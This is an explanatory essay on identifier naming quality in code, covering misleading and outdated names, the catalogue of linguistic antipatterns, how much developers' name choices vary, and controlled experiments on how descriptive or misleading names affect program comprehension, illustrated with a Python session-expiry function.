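# Identifier naming quality and misleading names in AI-written code

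## What identifier names do and the ways they can be wrong

An identifier is a name that a programmer chooses for a function, parameter, variable, class or other part of a program. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of large open-source projects in which identifiers made up about a third of the tokens (the separate words and symbols of the code) and two thirds of the characters. Identifiers also serve as documentation, and are often the only documentation. Descriptive names can help readers work faster, but readers can make errors when names are misleading.

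Language models now read and write code alongside people. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with limited human direction. The agent has to name what it writes, and a project can give it naming rules in a context file, a file of standing instructions such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The project can also use a linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules without running it. Linters are good at checking a name's form, such as lowercase words joined by underscores, but it is much harder to check whether a well-formed name accurately describes the code.

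### Renaming code without changing it

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, distinguish two roles of an identifier. The nominal role is to tie every use of a thing to the place that defines it. The descriptive role is to give a reader some idea of what the thing is. Execution normally depends on the nominal role alone. Take this short Python function:

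```python
def get_expired_sessions(store, now, limit):
    expired = []
    for key, session in list(store.items()):
        if now - session.last_seen > 30 * 60:
            expired.append(session)
            del store[key]
    return expired
```

Here `store` is a dictionary of login sessions, and times are in seconds. The function deletes all sessions idle for more than 30 minutes from the store and returns them as a list. The parameter `limit` appears only in the first line.

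Renaming the function to `f` and its parameters to `a`, `b` and `c`, at every reference to them, does not change how the program runs, so it is a behavior-preserving renaming. Shen and colleagues check their renamings by comparing syntax trees, the structures a compiler builds from source text. The trees before and after must match in everything except the renamed tokens.

The new name can even be false. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes code as having two channels, one for its formal behavior and one for human-readable intent, and alters only the second. In one example, a function that adds numbers is named `compute_max`.

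Renaming an identifier can break a program that looks names up while it runs. Shen and colleagues leave these cases out of their standard renamings. For example, a scheduler might read the text "get_expired_sessions" from a settings file and call the function with that name. Renaming the function would break the scheduler, and an editor that searches only the code for references would miss the name in the settings file.

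Public interfaces are the other common case. The author of a public function can't edit other people's programs to update the name where they call it. In Python, this problem extends to parameters, because callers can pass arguments by name. For example, the call `get_expired_sessions(store, now=t, limit=50)` fails if `limit` is renamed to `max_count`. *PEP 570*, the proposal that introduced positional-only parameters to Python, treats such a rename as a breaking change and provides syntax that prevents callers from using the parameter's name.

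### What a reader expects from a name

*Linguistic antipatterns* (Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol, 2015) starts from Brooks's 1983 theory of program comprehension. In this theory, a reader begins with a vague hypothesis about what a program does and refines it using clues in the text. A beacon is a feature of code, often a name, that a reader uses to guess the purpose of the whole. In the example, the main beacon is the function's name, and a reader who sees only a call to the function has few other clues.

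| Name | What a reader expects | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | It reads from the store and leaves it unchanged | It deletes every session it returns |
| `expired` | Each session has passed its own expiry time | It applies a fixed 30-minute idle rule |
| `sessions` | Several sessions come back | It returns a list of sessions, as expected |
| `store` | A collection of sessions | As expected, though the kind of collection is unclear |
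| `now` | The current time | As expected if the caller passes it, but the unit is unstated |
| `limit` | At most this many sessions come back | It ignores the value |

The two seriously misleading words are `get` and `limit`. A monitoring page that calls the function to count expired sessions will delete them, and will probably show zero if it calls again a moment later. A cleanup job that passes `limit=100` to work in small batches will receive the entire backlog, and the store will no longer have a copy.

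Programmers expect `get` to mean "read without changing" because they generally use the word that way, but Python doesn't enforce that meaning. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (2025) describes research that worked out the meanings of verbs in method names from the behavior of a large body of Java methods. In that research, a clash between a method's name and its behavior is called a naming bug.

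### Uninformative, vague, misleading and outdated names

An uninformative name, such as `a`, `tmp` or `data`, gives a reader little or no information. The loop variable `key` is nearly uninformative, but it does no harm there because it matters for only four lines.

A vague name describes the code accurately but would also fit code that does something else. Feitelson and colleagues asked people what `pay(hours, rate)` would do in a factory's software. Forty-nine thought it calculated the sum due, 36 thought it transferred the money, and only one mentioned both possibilities. If the function does transfer the money, a programmer who thinks it only calculates the sum may pay somebody twice.

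A misleading name leads a competent reader to a false belief about what the code does or holds, as `limit` does. The reader has no reason to check further, whereas someone who sees `tmp` at least knows to look. Feitelson and colleagues cite earlier work in which misleading names harmed readers more than using consecutive letters of the alphabet as names.

An outdated name was accurate until the code changed. Perhaps the first version of `get_expired_sessions` only read the store, and somebody added the `del` line later to keep the store from growing. The name misleads readers today whatever its history, but the history matters for prevention because a check when the name was chosen would have found nothing wrong.

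Changes to the code seem to be a common reason that names become misleading. Arnaoudova and colleagues asked developers why names in their own projects conflicted with the code, counting only answers from people who had written the code or knew it. The most frequent cause was evolution of the code, with eight mentions. Seven answers attributed the conflict to a design decision or personal preference, five to too little thought at the start, and two to reused code that nobody had adapted. These numbers are small, and the study had only 14 participants.

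A name-behavior mismatch exists when code behaves differently from what its name leads a reader to expect, whether or not anyone has been misled. For example, a team that has used `get_expired_sessions` for years knows that it deletes data. The name no longer misleads them, but the mismatch remains and could still mislead a person or coding agent who is new to the file.

### The catalogue of linguistic antipatterns

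A linguistic antipattern is a recurring kind of conflict between code and its names, types or comments. Arnaoudova and colleagues sampled files from three open-source Java projects, ArgoUML, Cocoon and Eclipse, until new examples stopped changing their categories. They identified 17 antipatterns, 12 for methods (functions that belong to a class) and 5 for attributes (variables that belong to a class). A Java programmer declares the type of value each method returns, or `void` if it returns nothing, so many of these conflicts are visible in a single line.

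| Group | Conflict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method does more than its name suggests | A "get" method does more than fetch | `getImageData` builds a new object on every call |
| | An "is" method returns more than true or false | `isValid` returns an integer |
| | A "set" method returns a value | `setBreadth` returns a new `Dimension` |
| | Singular name, several results | `getExpansion` returns a `List` |
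| Method does less | The comment describes a condition that the code lacks | `getChildren` always returns an empty array |
| | A check reports no outcome | `checkCollision` returns nothing |
| | A "get" method returns nothing | `getMethodBodies` is `void` |
| | A yes-or-no question has no answer | `isValid` is `void` |
| | A conversion returns no result | `javaToNative` is `void` |
| | Plural name, single result | `getStats` returns one Boolean |
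| Method does the opposite | Name against return type | `disable` returns a `ControlEnableState` |
| | Name against comment | `isNavigateForwardEnabled` has a comment about going back |
| Attribute holds more | Singular name, collection inside | `target` is a `Vector` |
| | True-or-false name, other type | `isReached` is an array of integers |
| Attribute holds less | Plural name, single value | `stats` is a Boolean |
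| Attribute holds the opposite | Name against type | `start` is an `MAssociationEnd` |
| | Name against comment | `INCLUDE_NAME_DEFAULT` has a comment about an "exclude pattern" |

Some of these antipatterns are much worse than others, and working developers don't object to all of them. Arnaoudova and colleagues showed 30 outside developers, mostly graduate students, 25 pieces of code, including eight clean controls. Overall, 69% judged the antipatterns poor or very poor practice. The share was above 80% for four of them: the "get" method that returns nothing, the unanswered question, and the two cases of a comment that contradicts its code. Among the 14 developers who worked on the affected projects, only 51% overall judged the antipatterns that harshly, even though the researchers had first given them the definition of each one. Familiarity probably explains some of the leniency, and context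 that outsiders lack may also contribute.

The deletion in `get_expired_sessions` belongs in the table's first row, with the "get" methods that do more than fetch. The outside developers minded that antipattern least, at 36%, but the code they saw only created a new object each time. I suspect more of them would have minded a "get" method that destroys data. The table has no row for the ignored `limit`. The nearest entry is the unimplemented condition, which requires a comment describing the missing behavior. So the catalogue covers conflicts between names, declared types and comments well, but it is less complete on the ways a function's body can depart from its signature.

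Developers often leave a bad name in place after learning about it. They removed five of the 47 examples that Arnaoudova and colleagues pointed out to them. In a separate survey reported in *Towards Improving the Code Lexicon and its Consistency*, Arnaoudova (2014) found that the effort involved, the risk of introducing a bug and the effect on other projects discourage developers from renaming, as do the run-time lookups and public interfaces described above. Arnaoudova recommends flagging such names while people are writing the code, before anything else depends on them.

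### Why no single correct name exists

The programmer could repair the example by renaming the function `remove_idle_sessions`, `pop_stale_sessions` or `evict_inactive_sessions`. All three names are accurate, and each is a defensible choice about what to include. The first does not indicate that the function returns the sessions to its caller, `pop` indicates this only to readers who know the convention, and none of the names includes the 30 minutes.

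Feitelson and colleagues measured how much such choices differ. In their first experiment, 234 students and professional developers named things in short programming scenarios, such as an elevator or a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. People tend to reuse words from a task description in the names they choose. When an English description used the word "benefit", practically everyone put "benefit" in the name. The researchers therefore gave many participants the description in Hebrew, and got "treat", "gift" and "bonus" as well. In *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research*, Regev, Soloveitchik and Feitelson (2021) later replaced the key words with emojis for 46 respondents, and also got more varied words than with English descriptions.

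To estimate the chance that two developers pick the same name, the 2021 study took the share of answers p that each name received, squared it and added up the squares:

P = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Across 47 naming questions, the median chance that two people chose the same name was 6.9%, with a range from 2.5% to 64.6%. The highest value was for the maze data structure, which most people called some form of "maze". If anything, these figures are too high, because the formula counts each answer as matching itself. For one function, 41 people gave 40 different names, so only one of the 820 possible pairs of people agreed, but the formula puts the chance of agreement at about 2.5%.

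People understood names far more uniformly than they produced them. Of 100 respondents, 98 agreed that `arrangeFilesByName(files)` sorts a list of files, but 69 expected it to return a sorted list and 29 said it could return nothing. Asked about `resize(factor)` for an image, 30% said specifically that it enlarges the image and three people said it shrinks the image. When they wrote the line of code that updates the width, 60% multiplied by the factor, 5% divided by it and 22% set the width equal to it. So readers usually understand the gist of a name but differ on details such as side effects and return values, which is where `get_expired_sessions` goes wrong.

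Feitelson and colleagues explain the variety with a three-step model of naming, whose steps need not be conscious or happen in order:

1. Choose the concepts that the name should include.
2. Choose a word for each concept.
3. Arrange the words into a name.

For the session function, the concepts might be removal, idleness and sessions, the word for idleness might be "idle", "stale" or "inactive", and the verb might come first. Just three reasonable choices at each of these three steps give 27 possible names.

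Using the model deliberately may also help people choose better names. In a second experiment, 100 new participants (334 across both experiments) learned the three steps before naming things in the same kind of scenario. Two judges compared their names with those from the first experiment and, where they agreed, preferred the names made with the model two to one. The experiment did not show whether the model itself helped or whether any prompt to think harder would have worked as well.

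Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, tested a simpler prompt. They divided 150 people into three equal groups. One learned the model, one was told that long, detailed names are better, and one got no advice. Judges gave the model group's names an average of 6.22 out of 10, compared with about 5.6 for each of the other groups. The advice to use long names had no visible effect on name length, so the experiment shows that the advice fails, but not whether longer names would have helped.

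The same researchers repeated the basic naming experiment using real code instead of verbal scenarios, and found a median chance of agreement of 6.0%. They traced much of the disagreement to the first step of the model. Some concepts are universal, and nearly everyone includes them. Others are alternatives. For example, when naming a constant that holds the points per correct answer in a quiz, some people attached the points to the "question" and others to the "answer", but nobody used both. Some concepts are optional, like the word "correct" in the same names.

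In both studies, the judges rated names against a description of the task, without seeing any code. They preferred names with more words, and each extra word raised the grade by about 1.1 points in Alpern and colleagues' data. But each concept added to a name is another detail that a later edit can make false. For example, `remove_sessions_idle_30_minutes` is more informative than `remove_idle_sessions`, but it becomes false if someone changes the timeout to 20 minutes.

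## How descriptive names speed up reading

The judges who preferred longer names never saw any code, so we can't tell from their grades whether such names help anyone read it. Other researchers have given people the same program with different names and measured how well or how fast they understood it. The clearest gains came from using words instead of single letters. The gains were modest, though, and some experiments showed no reliable gain.

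### Why words might help and length might hurt

Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person thinks about it. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) write in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* that new information lasts there for about 15 to 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it. A programmer tracing a function has to keep track of several variables at once, and descriptive names could make this easier in two ways.

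One explanation for why descriptive names speed up reading is that a word can activate a concept in long-term memory. A reader who sees `isPrimeNumber` can immediately use what they know about prime numbers, while a reader who sees `pn` has to work out what the variable holds and then remember it.

Descriptive names also help with chunking, in which a person groups several details into one larger unit. *Effective Identifier Names for Comprehension and Memory* (Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues) gives the example of "ibmciairs", which is nine separate letters until the reader notices IBM, CIA and IRS, and then three items. In code, someone who has understood a function called `capitalizeFirstLetter` can remember one operation and forget the lines that split the word, change a letter and rejoin the pieces.

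Long names can also be harder to remember. People remember lists of short words more easily than lists of long ones, which psychologists call the word-length effect. Lawrie and colleagues found a similar effect in code, where each extra syllable in a function's names lowered the share of those names that people later recognized by 1.4% on average. Schankin and colleagues describe an experiment by Binkley and colleagues in which longer names took longer to memorize, but experienced Java developers recalled them just as well if they could connect the names to something they already knew.

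A longer name should help if the extra characters tell the reader something useful. Otherwise it just takes up room. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues quote Kernighan and Pike, who thought that `n` could be enough inside a function, `npoints` was fine and `numberOfPoints` was "overkill".

### Letters, abbreviations and words

Lawrie and colleagues tested six textbook algorithms and six pieces of production code, each 8 to 36 lines long. They removed the comments and made three versions of each function, one with full words as names, one with abbreviations and one with single letters. Most of the abbreviations were common ones, such as `len` for `length`. Where they knew of none, they asked a professional programmer to invent one.

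About a quarter of the 128 participants were students, and some of the professionals had worked for over forty years. Each person read a function for a minute or two without taking notes. On the next screen, they described what it did and rated their confidence. On a third screen, they picked the names they remembered seeing from a list of six. Two of the researchers graded the descriptions from 0 to 5.

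| Names in the code | Average description score | Average confidence | Names correctly recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 3.10 | 3.07 | 72% |
| Abbreviations | 3.72 | 3.55 | 81% |
| Full words | 3.91 | 3.68 | 81% |

Letters did significantly worse on all three measures. Words and abbreviations didn't differ significantly from each other on any of them. (By the usual cutoff, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.)

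The effect of names varied a lot between functions. When the researchers analyzed the twelve functions separately, only three showed a significant difference in description scores. One was the sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for finding prime numbers, whose main variable was `isPrimeNumber`, `isPriNum` or `pn` depending on the version. Its descriptions averaged 4.98 with words and about 4.48 with abbreviations, and scored significantly lower with letters than with either. For quicksort, a famous sorting algorithm, letters didn't have their usual disadvantage. Lawrie and colleagues think programmers know quicksort so well that they can recognize it from its structure alone.

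The mistakes people made in the memory test fit the idea that names connect to concepts in long-term memory. People often picked the right concept in the wrong form, confusing `buf` with `buffer` or `n` with `number`, apparently because they remembered the concept but not the spelling. They were about four times as likely to make this mistake as to get both the concept and the form wrong. However, they were almost as likely to make the opposite mistake and pick a name in the right form for a concept that wasn't in the code.

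Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt compared the same three styles by asking participants to find a defect, a task closer to ordinary programming work. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) describes the participants as 72 professional C# developers. The study was within-subjects, comparing each person's performance under different conditions. Beniamini and colleagues report that the developers were 19% faster on average with full words. Schankin and colleagues add that words beat both abbreviations and letters, and that the advantage appeared only when the task required an in-depth understanding of the code.

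This conflicts with what Lawrie and colleagues found about abbreviations. Defect-finding time may be the more sensitive measure. The choice of abbreviations could also explain the difference, because some are much easier to read than others. Lawrie and colleagues mention an older study by Takang and colleagues that kept two letters of each word, turning `CalculateNumericScore` into `CaNuSc`. Few readers could guess the original name from that, whereas most programmers easily read `len` as "length".

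### Single words and compound names

Schankin and colleagues asked whether more detailed names would work better than ordinary single words. Hofmeister and Holt worked on both studies, and this one adapted Hofmeister's software, so the two are not fully independent.

The team wrote four Java classes of 27 lines each and gave each class a short and a descriptive set of names. One of the classes converts text like `text_in_notation` to `textInNotation`:

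| Part of the code | Short names | Descriptive names |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | `camelcase` | `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` |
| Pieces of the input | `parts` | `singleWordParts` |
| Line with the defect | `result += lowercase(parts[i])` | `convertedInput += lowercaseFirstLetter(singleWordParts[i])` |

The last line should capitalize each piece, but it doesn't. This is a semantic defect. The program runs but gives the wrong result, and a reader needs to know what the code is for to find the mistake. Each participant looked for two semantic defects and then two syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can find without understanding the program. Participants saw both naming styles for each kind of error. They read through a window that showed seven lines at a time, so the researchers could record where they were looking.

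The 88 developers in the final sample had a median age of 23. With descriptive names they found semantic defects 29.5 seconds faster, or about 14%. They also spent a larger share of their time on the lines before the defect and changed reading direction 24% less often, as one would expect if they had less need to go back and check what a variable held. Naming style made no significant difference for syntax errors, though the experiment was probably large enough to detect all but a fairly small effect.

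The evidence for the 14% gain is not strong. The p-value was 0.048, just under the 5% cutoff, and naming style explained about 2% of the variation in times. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true gain) from almost zero to nearly a minute.

The researchers also excluded 99 of the 187 people who started, for reasons such as leaving before the end, taking more than ten minutes over a defect or needing more than three attempts. The measured times therefore come only from people who found every defect reasonably quickly, and would not reveal whether short names made some people give up.

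Schankin and colleagues then split the sample at the median of programming experience. The more experienced half took 208 seconds with short names and 160 with descriptive ones, about 23% less time. The less experienced half took about 5% less time with descriptive names, which was not a significant difference. The researchers suggest that experienced programmers have more knowledge for a good name to activate. They also suggest that experienced programmers are used to descriptive names, so the short ones distracted them.

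This split was exploratory, and the researchers note that it can't show that the two groups differ. They tested each group separately, so one could pass the significance cutoff and the other fail even if the true gain were the same in both. The "experienced" half were also quite young, with medians of 24 years of age and eight years of programming.

### Experiments that found no clear benefit

Beniamini and colleagues gave 56 students two functions to work on. The first, a page of Java code that fills gaps in a list of web addresses, had a bug that left out the first page of a forum. In one version, every variable had a full name. In another, the loop variables and a related local variable had single-letter names. In the third, the parameters and the most important list had single-letter names, which one would expect to do the most harm there.

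Eleven of 17 students succeeded with the full names, 13 of 18 with letters for the minor variables, and 18 of 21 with letters for the important ones. Among students who succeeded, the average times were 15.5, 18.6 and 17.4 minutes, respectively. None of these differences was significant. The odds of success were about three times higher with letters for the important variables than with full names, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.68 to 15.8. The results are therefore compatible with anything from letters being somewhat harmful to their being extremely helpful.

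The second function, a short piece of C, counts the bits set to 1 in some data. Seven of the 26 students who saw full names worked out its purpose, as did eight of the 28 who saw single letters. The function was probably too hard for many of them, since more than half were only finishing their first year. Beniamini and colleagues write that good names won't be enough for students who lack the necessary background. They also note that their failure to show a difference doesn't mean there is none.

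Nevertheless, when Beniamini and colleagues showed the students pairs of functions, between 71% and 82% preferred the version with longer names in each pair. In a separate online survey, the researchers found that many programmers associate `i` with a loop index and `s` with a string (a piece of text). A single letter can therefore also bring a concept to mind if its use is conventional.

*Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code* (Scanniello, Risi and colleagues, TOSEM, 2017) compared abbreviated names with full-word names in four experiments with 100 participants. The researchers planted small faults, such as one operator swapped for another, in programs of about 200 to 1,400 lines, and each participant fixed faults in code with both naming styles. The effectiveness score below runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attempted fixes that were correct with the share of all faults fixed.

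| Participants | Language | Minutes, words | Minutes, abbreviations | Effectiveness, words | Effectiveness, abbreviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 bachelor's students | C | 73.5 | 78.4 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 19 master's students | C | 38.9 | 38.1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 16 master's students | Java | 47.7 | 45.7 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 16 novice professionals | Java | 47.9 | 50.1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Naming style had no significant effect on time, effectiveness or efficiency, which the researchers defined as effectiveness divided by time. Average efficiency was still 10% to 28% lower with abbreviations in all four experiments. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.103), but the results don't rule out a modest advantage for full words.

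Scanniello and colleagues also watched six professional developers fix two real faults in JGraphT, a Java library of about 6,000 lines. The three developers with abbreviated names worked more methodically and studied the overall structure before changing anything. The three with full-word names skimmed and guessed more. Abbreviations made the code harder to search, because a developer who types "vertex" won't find `v`. Neither group was clearly more successful, though three people per group is too few to conclude much. If the pattern is real, it would help explain the null results, because more careful reading can make up for less helpful names.

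Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a recent test in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*. They were studying code deliberately made hard to read, not replicating the earlier studies. They asked 50 undergraduates to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Some saw the original variable names, and others saw neutral ones such as `var_bc5a`. The function itself had a generic name in both versions, so the most useful beacon was already missing.

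Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 40.5% with the original names to 38.7% with neutral ones, because a rise in Python from 38% to 53% offset most of a drop in JavaScript from 43% to 21%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged wrong guesses and that neutral names made people trace the code properly. But the percentages for each language rest on only 47 to 67 answers each, and the Python and JavaScript questions were different, so the reversal may not have much to do with the languages. Renaming also seems to have slowed people down, as average response times rose by about a minute after the researchers altered the code.

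### Why the results differ

The clearest pattern is that names help when a task requires understanding the code. A reader can find a missing bracket without knowing what `singleWordParts` means. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva et al., 2026) provides some independent support for treating these tasks differently. Five professional engineers, four of them in senior roles, ranked eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand, and 44 students then answered questions about the same methods. The time students took to predict a method's output closely matched the engineers' ranking, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. The time they took to answer questions about syntax did not match the ranking (−0.21).

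Arvan and colleagues also found that time was generally a better guide to difficulty than correctness was. This somewhat favors the experiments that timed people, and is a reason not to rely too much on graded descriptions like those Lawrie and colleagues used. The finding is not conclusive here, because Arvan and colleagues left the names unchanged and did not test defect-finding.

The benefit of descriptive names also depends on how much the reader already knows. Names add little when a reader recognizes quicksort from its shape or when somebody has just explained the program. Beniamini and colleagues gave students a full description of the first function, with examples, before the students began. Scanniello and colleagues gave participants a statement of each program's purpose and a report describing each fault, and let them run the code and use a debugger. Participants in the experiment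 by Schankin and colleagues couldn't run anything and had to rely on the names, the structure and a short comment at the top of the code.

The effect of the reader's experience is harder to interpret. Lawrie and colleagues found that single letters did more harm to people who were less comfortable with the programming languages, while Schankin and colleagues saw a larger gain among experienced programmers. These results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Replacing words with letters removes nearly all the help a name can give, and a weaker programmer may struggle to recover the meaning from the code. Replacing `parts` with `singleWordParts` adds detail to a name that was already reasonable, and perhaps only a more experienced reader can use that detail. None of the experiments discussed here tested this explanation.

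The quality of the "full" names also varied. In Avidan and Feitelson's *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, the original names in three of six production methods had no significant advantage over single letters because they were poor and sometimes misleading. Abbreviations can also be good names. When Scanniello and colleagues asked participants to write out the abbreviations in full, between 77% and 95% of the answers they gave were correct on average. Two versions of a name should help about equally if they carry the same information, whatever their length.

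Length alone is a poor measure of a name's quality, whether a person or a language model chose it. Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between name length and accuracy. Studies of real projects have had mixed results. Schankin and colleagues cite work by Butler and colleagues in which code quality was best where names had two to four words. Beniamini and colleagues cite work by Aman and colleagues in which long local variable names predicted more changes after release. Aman and colleagues suggest that programmers use long names to make up for problematic code. If so, the long names did not cause the problems.

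### What a 14% gain means for everyday work

The 14% time saving was measured on people looking for a planted defect in 27 lines they had never seen before. It can't be assumed to hold for developers at work, who often know the code already and can run it, search it or ask a colleague. Arvan and colleagues cite estimates that developers spend 58% to 70% of their time understanding code, but multiplying those figures by 14% does not justify claiming that descriptive names save 8% to 10% of a developer's working time.

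The experiment also changed every name at once, from one consistent style to another. A real project mixes good and bad names, and improving a few of them would presumably save less time. But the short names in the experiment were decent, so replacing really bad names might save more. Names may also matter more in a large program, where readers often see a function's name far from its code. Schankin and colleagues suspect that informative names are more important for functions than for local variables, but they didn't test this.

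The 14% figure also measures only speed. People made about as many failed attempts to report a defect with one set of names as with the other, so the experiment gives no sign that descriptive names made them more accurate.

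## How misleading names cause errors in human readers

A misleading name can do more harm than slowing readers down, because those who trust it may end up confident in a wrong answer. The most direct evidence comes from a study in which nine professional developers read real library methods. All the wrong answers came from developers who had seen the original variable names from the start.

### How a name leads to a wrong belief

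Brooks's theory that readers begin with a hypothesis and refine it also explains how they misread code. In the `get_expired_sessions` example, the name suggests a function that finds expired sessions and returns them. A reader checking this hypothesis would expect a loop, a comparison with the current time and a list at the end, and would find all three. Five of the six lines in the body fit it, all except the `del` line. Those five lines are weak evidence because they would fit the name `remove_idle_sessions` just as well, but a reader has to think of that alternative to notice this.

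*Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six models of how programmers understand code. It describes programmers matching code to their expectations until they believe they understand it. They can therefore stop too early if a wrong hypothesis seems right.

A summary table from a systematic review, the *Extended Online Appendix*, describes an experiment by Koenemann and Robertson (1991) that helps explain why a misleading name might be worse than a meaningless one. Experienced programmers thought aloud while modifying a program. They worked mostly from hypotheses, and read closely from the bottom up when a hypothesis had failed, when they had none, or when the code bore directly on their task. A reader who sees a function called `f` has no hypothesis and so has a reason to read closely, but a misleading name gives the reader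 a hypothesis that seems to work, and so less reason to check the code.

The same appendix covers experiments by Wiedenbeck (1991), who gave novice and advanced programmers code with or without a false beacon. False beacons tended to mislead people about what a program did. The advanced programmers relied on beacons more than the novices did, so experience may not offer much protection. However, early research on beacons often used characteristic fragments of code instead of names, so this result is stronger evidence that false cues mislead readers in general than that misleading identifiers do.

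Soloway and Ehrlich's work from 1984 did involve a name. They asked programmers to fill in the missing comparison sign in programs like this one, simplified here:

```python
max = 1000000
for number in numbers:
    if number ___ max:
        max = number
```

The variable's name, `max`, suggests `>`, but the correct answer is `<` because the loop finds the smallest number. The only clue is the large starting value, which would make no sense in a search for the largest. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, argues that this was an unfair test of the rule that a variable's name should reflect its function. Calling a minimum `max` directly contradicts that function, and the name is prominent while the starting value is easy to miss.

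### Six library methods with and without their variable names

Avidan and Feitelson wanted to know how much variable names help, and whether parameters matter more than local variables, which exist only inside a method. They took six real Java methods of 15 to 30 lines from three popular libraries, Apache Commons, Google Guava and the Spring Framework, and didn't choose them for their bad names. All six work on arrays or strings, so readers didn't need to know about any particular business. In every version, the researchers replaced the method's own name with `xxx`.

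The nine participants worked in the same division of a large technology company in Israel and had 3 to 20 years of experience. For some methods, a participant saw all the original variable names from the start. For the others, he went through three stages:

1. Every variable was a single letter, assigned in alphabetical order.
2. Either the parameters or the local variables got their original names back, at random.
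3. The remaining variables got theirs back too.

Each stage lasted up to ten minutes. Participants thought aloud and could use pen and paper, but they couldn't run the code. The experimenter read their explanations back to them and asked follow-up questions without revealing whether the explanations were right. The 38 sessions took about 22 hours in total.

The researchers timed each person until their first correct answer, even if some original names had appeared by then, so the staged times are probably shorter than people would need with no names at all.

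| Method | What it does | Minutes, original names | Minutes, staged names | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | Reverses part of an array | 2.5–8 | 7–19 | Original names significantly faster |
| `indexOfAny` | Finds the first match for any of several strings | 2–7 | 12.5–22 | Original names significantly faster |
| `substringsBetween` | Extracts the text between pairs of tags | 6–15 | 15–18 | Original names significantly faster |
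| `repeat` | Repeats a string several times | 3.5–6.5 | 5–11 | No significant difference |
| `replaceChars` | Swaps individual characters | 4.5–10 | 8–12 | Two of four wrong with original names |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | Shortens a string by cutting its middle | Similar | Similar | One gave up and one was wrong with original names |

The first three results are impressive for such small groups because the times barely overlap. The result for `repeat` is much less informative because only three people read each version, so even completely separate times would have reached borderline significance at best. The names still made some difference to how people worked. Everyone in the staged group looked up the documentation for an unfamiliar system function that `repeat` calls, and nobody with the original names did.

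Names also affected which parts of the code readers understood. `reverse` works on a range that excludes its end index, which is why the code subtracts 1. All six staged readers missed this exclusion until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`. One said he had noticed the subtraction from the start "but did not treat it right". Since a name can change how a reader understands a line he has already seen, a bad one can presumably lead him to dismiss a line that matters.

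### Where the original names misled people

The method `replaceChars` takes a piece of text and two more strings, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. A condensed Python version looks like this:

```python
def xxx(text, searchChars, replaceChars):
    result = ""
    for ch in text:
        position = searchChars.find(ch)
        if position < 0:
            result += ch
        elif position < len(replaceChars):
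            result += replaceChars[position]
    return result
```

The loop checks whether each character of the text is in `searchChars`. If it is, the loop writes the character at the same position in `replaceChars`, or nothing if `replaceChars` is too short. Otherwise it copies the character unchanged.

Four people saw this method with its original names. Within a few minutes, three of them said the parameters made its purpose fairly clear and they only had to verify that it was a simple string replacement. One of the three changed his mind after studying the code further, but the other two kept their first idea and gave the same wrong answer. Everyone in the staged group answered correctly.

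A reader could test the method and still keep the wrong idea. Suppose `searchChars` is "an" and `replaceChars` is "ox". Both an ordinary search-and-replace and this method turn "ban" into "box", so a reader who tried only that word would not notice the mistake. But "banana" becomes "boxoxa" with an ordinary replacement and "boxoxo" with this method.

The name `searchChars` is literally true, since the string holds characters to search for. But its declared type is `String`, which suggests that the method will treat it as one piece of text. Avidan and Feitelson add that "chars" and "string" can sound like synonyms to people whose first language isn't English. Some participants suggested declaring both parameters as arrays of characters, which would fix the mismatch without renaming either parameter.

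Given a target length of 6 and ".." as the replacement, `abbreviateMiddle` turns "abcdefghij" into "ab..ij". The number of original characters to keep, 4 in this example, is stored in an integer with the misleading name `targetSting`, a typo for "targetString" in the library's source. The researchers suggest `lengthToCopy` instead. They also criticize the parameter `length`, which led participants to ask "length of what?"

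With these names, one person gave up after 21 minutes and another reached a wrong answer, while all the staged readers succeeded in about the same time. The names may not fully explain the difficulty, because participants also found the method's purpose strange and all of them had to check every line.

### Parameters and local variables

When asked at the end of each staged session which names had helped more, participants chose the parameter names in 79% of cases. For `reverse` and `indexOfAny`, all ten staged readers reached the right answer only after seeing the parameter names, whether those came first or second.

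Developers may choose parameter names more carefully than local variable names because other programmers see them. Parameters also give the reader a starting point at the top of a method, and a reader can often work out what a local variable means from the line that computes it. In `substringsBetween` and `replaceChars`, however, the first set of names revealed was always enough to understand the method, whether it was the parameters or the local variables. In `substringsBetween`, both sets contained the useful words. For example, the parameter `open` has a matching local variable `openLen`.

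The question may have favored parameters too. Somebody explaining what a method does needs to know its inputs, but somebody looking for a bug in the middle of it may care more about the local variables. The 79% also describes how useful people found accurate and inaccurate names together. The experiment didn't compare misleading parameter names with misleading local variable names, though it would be reasonable to guess that the parameter names do more damage.

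### Is a misleading name worse than a meaningless one?

Avidan and Feitelson conclude that it is. All four failures, two in `replaceChars` and two in `abbreviateMiddle`, came from people who had the original names throughout. But the numbers are very small. If two of eight readers were going to fail at `replaceChars` whichever names they saw, both would land in the original-names group by chance about 21% of the time. The figure for both methods together is about 4%, but that overstates the evidence, because the researchers singled out these methods after seeing the results and many of the same people read both.

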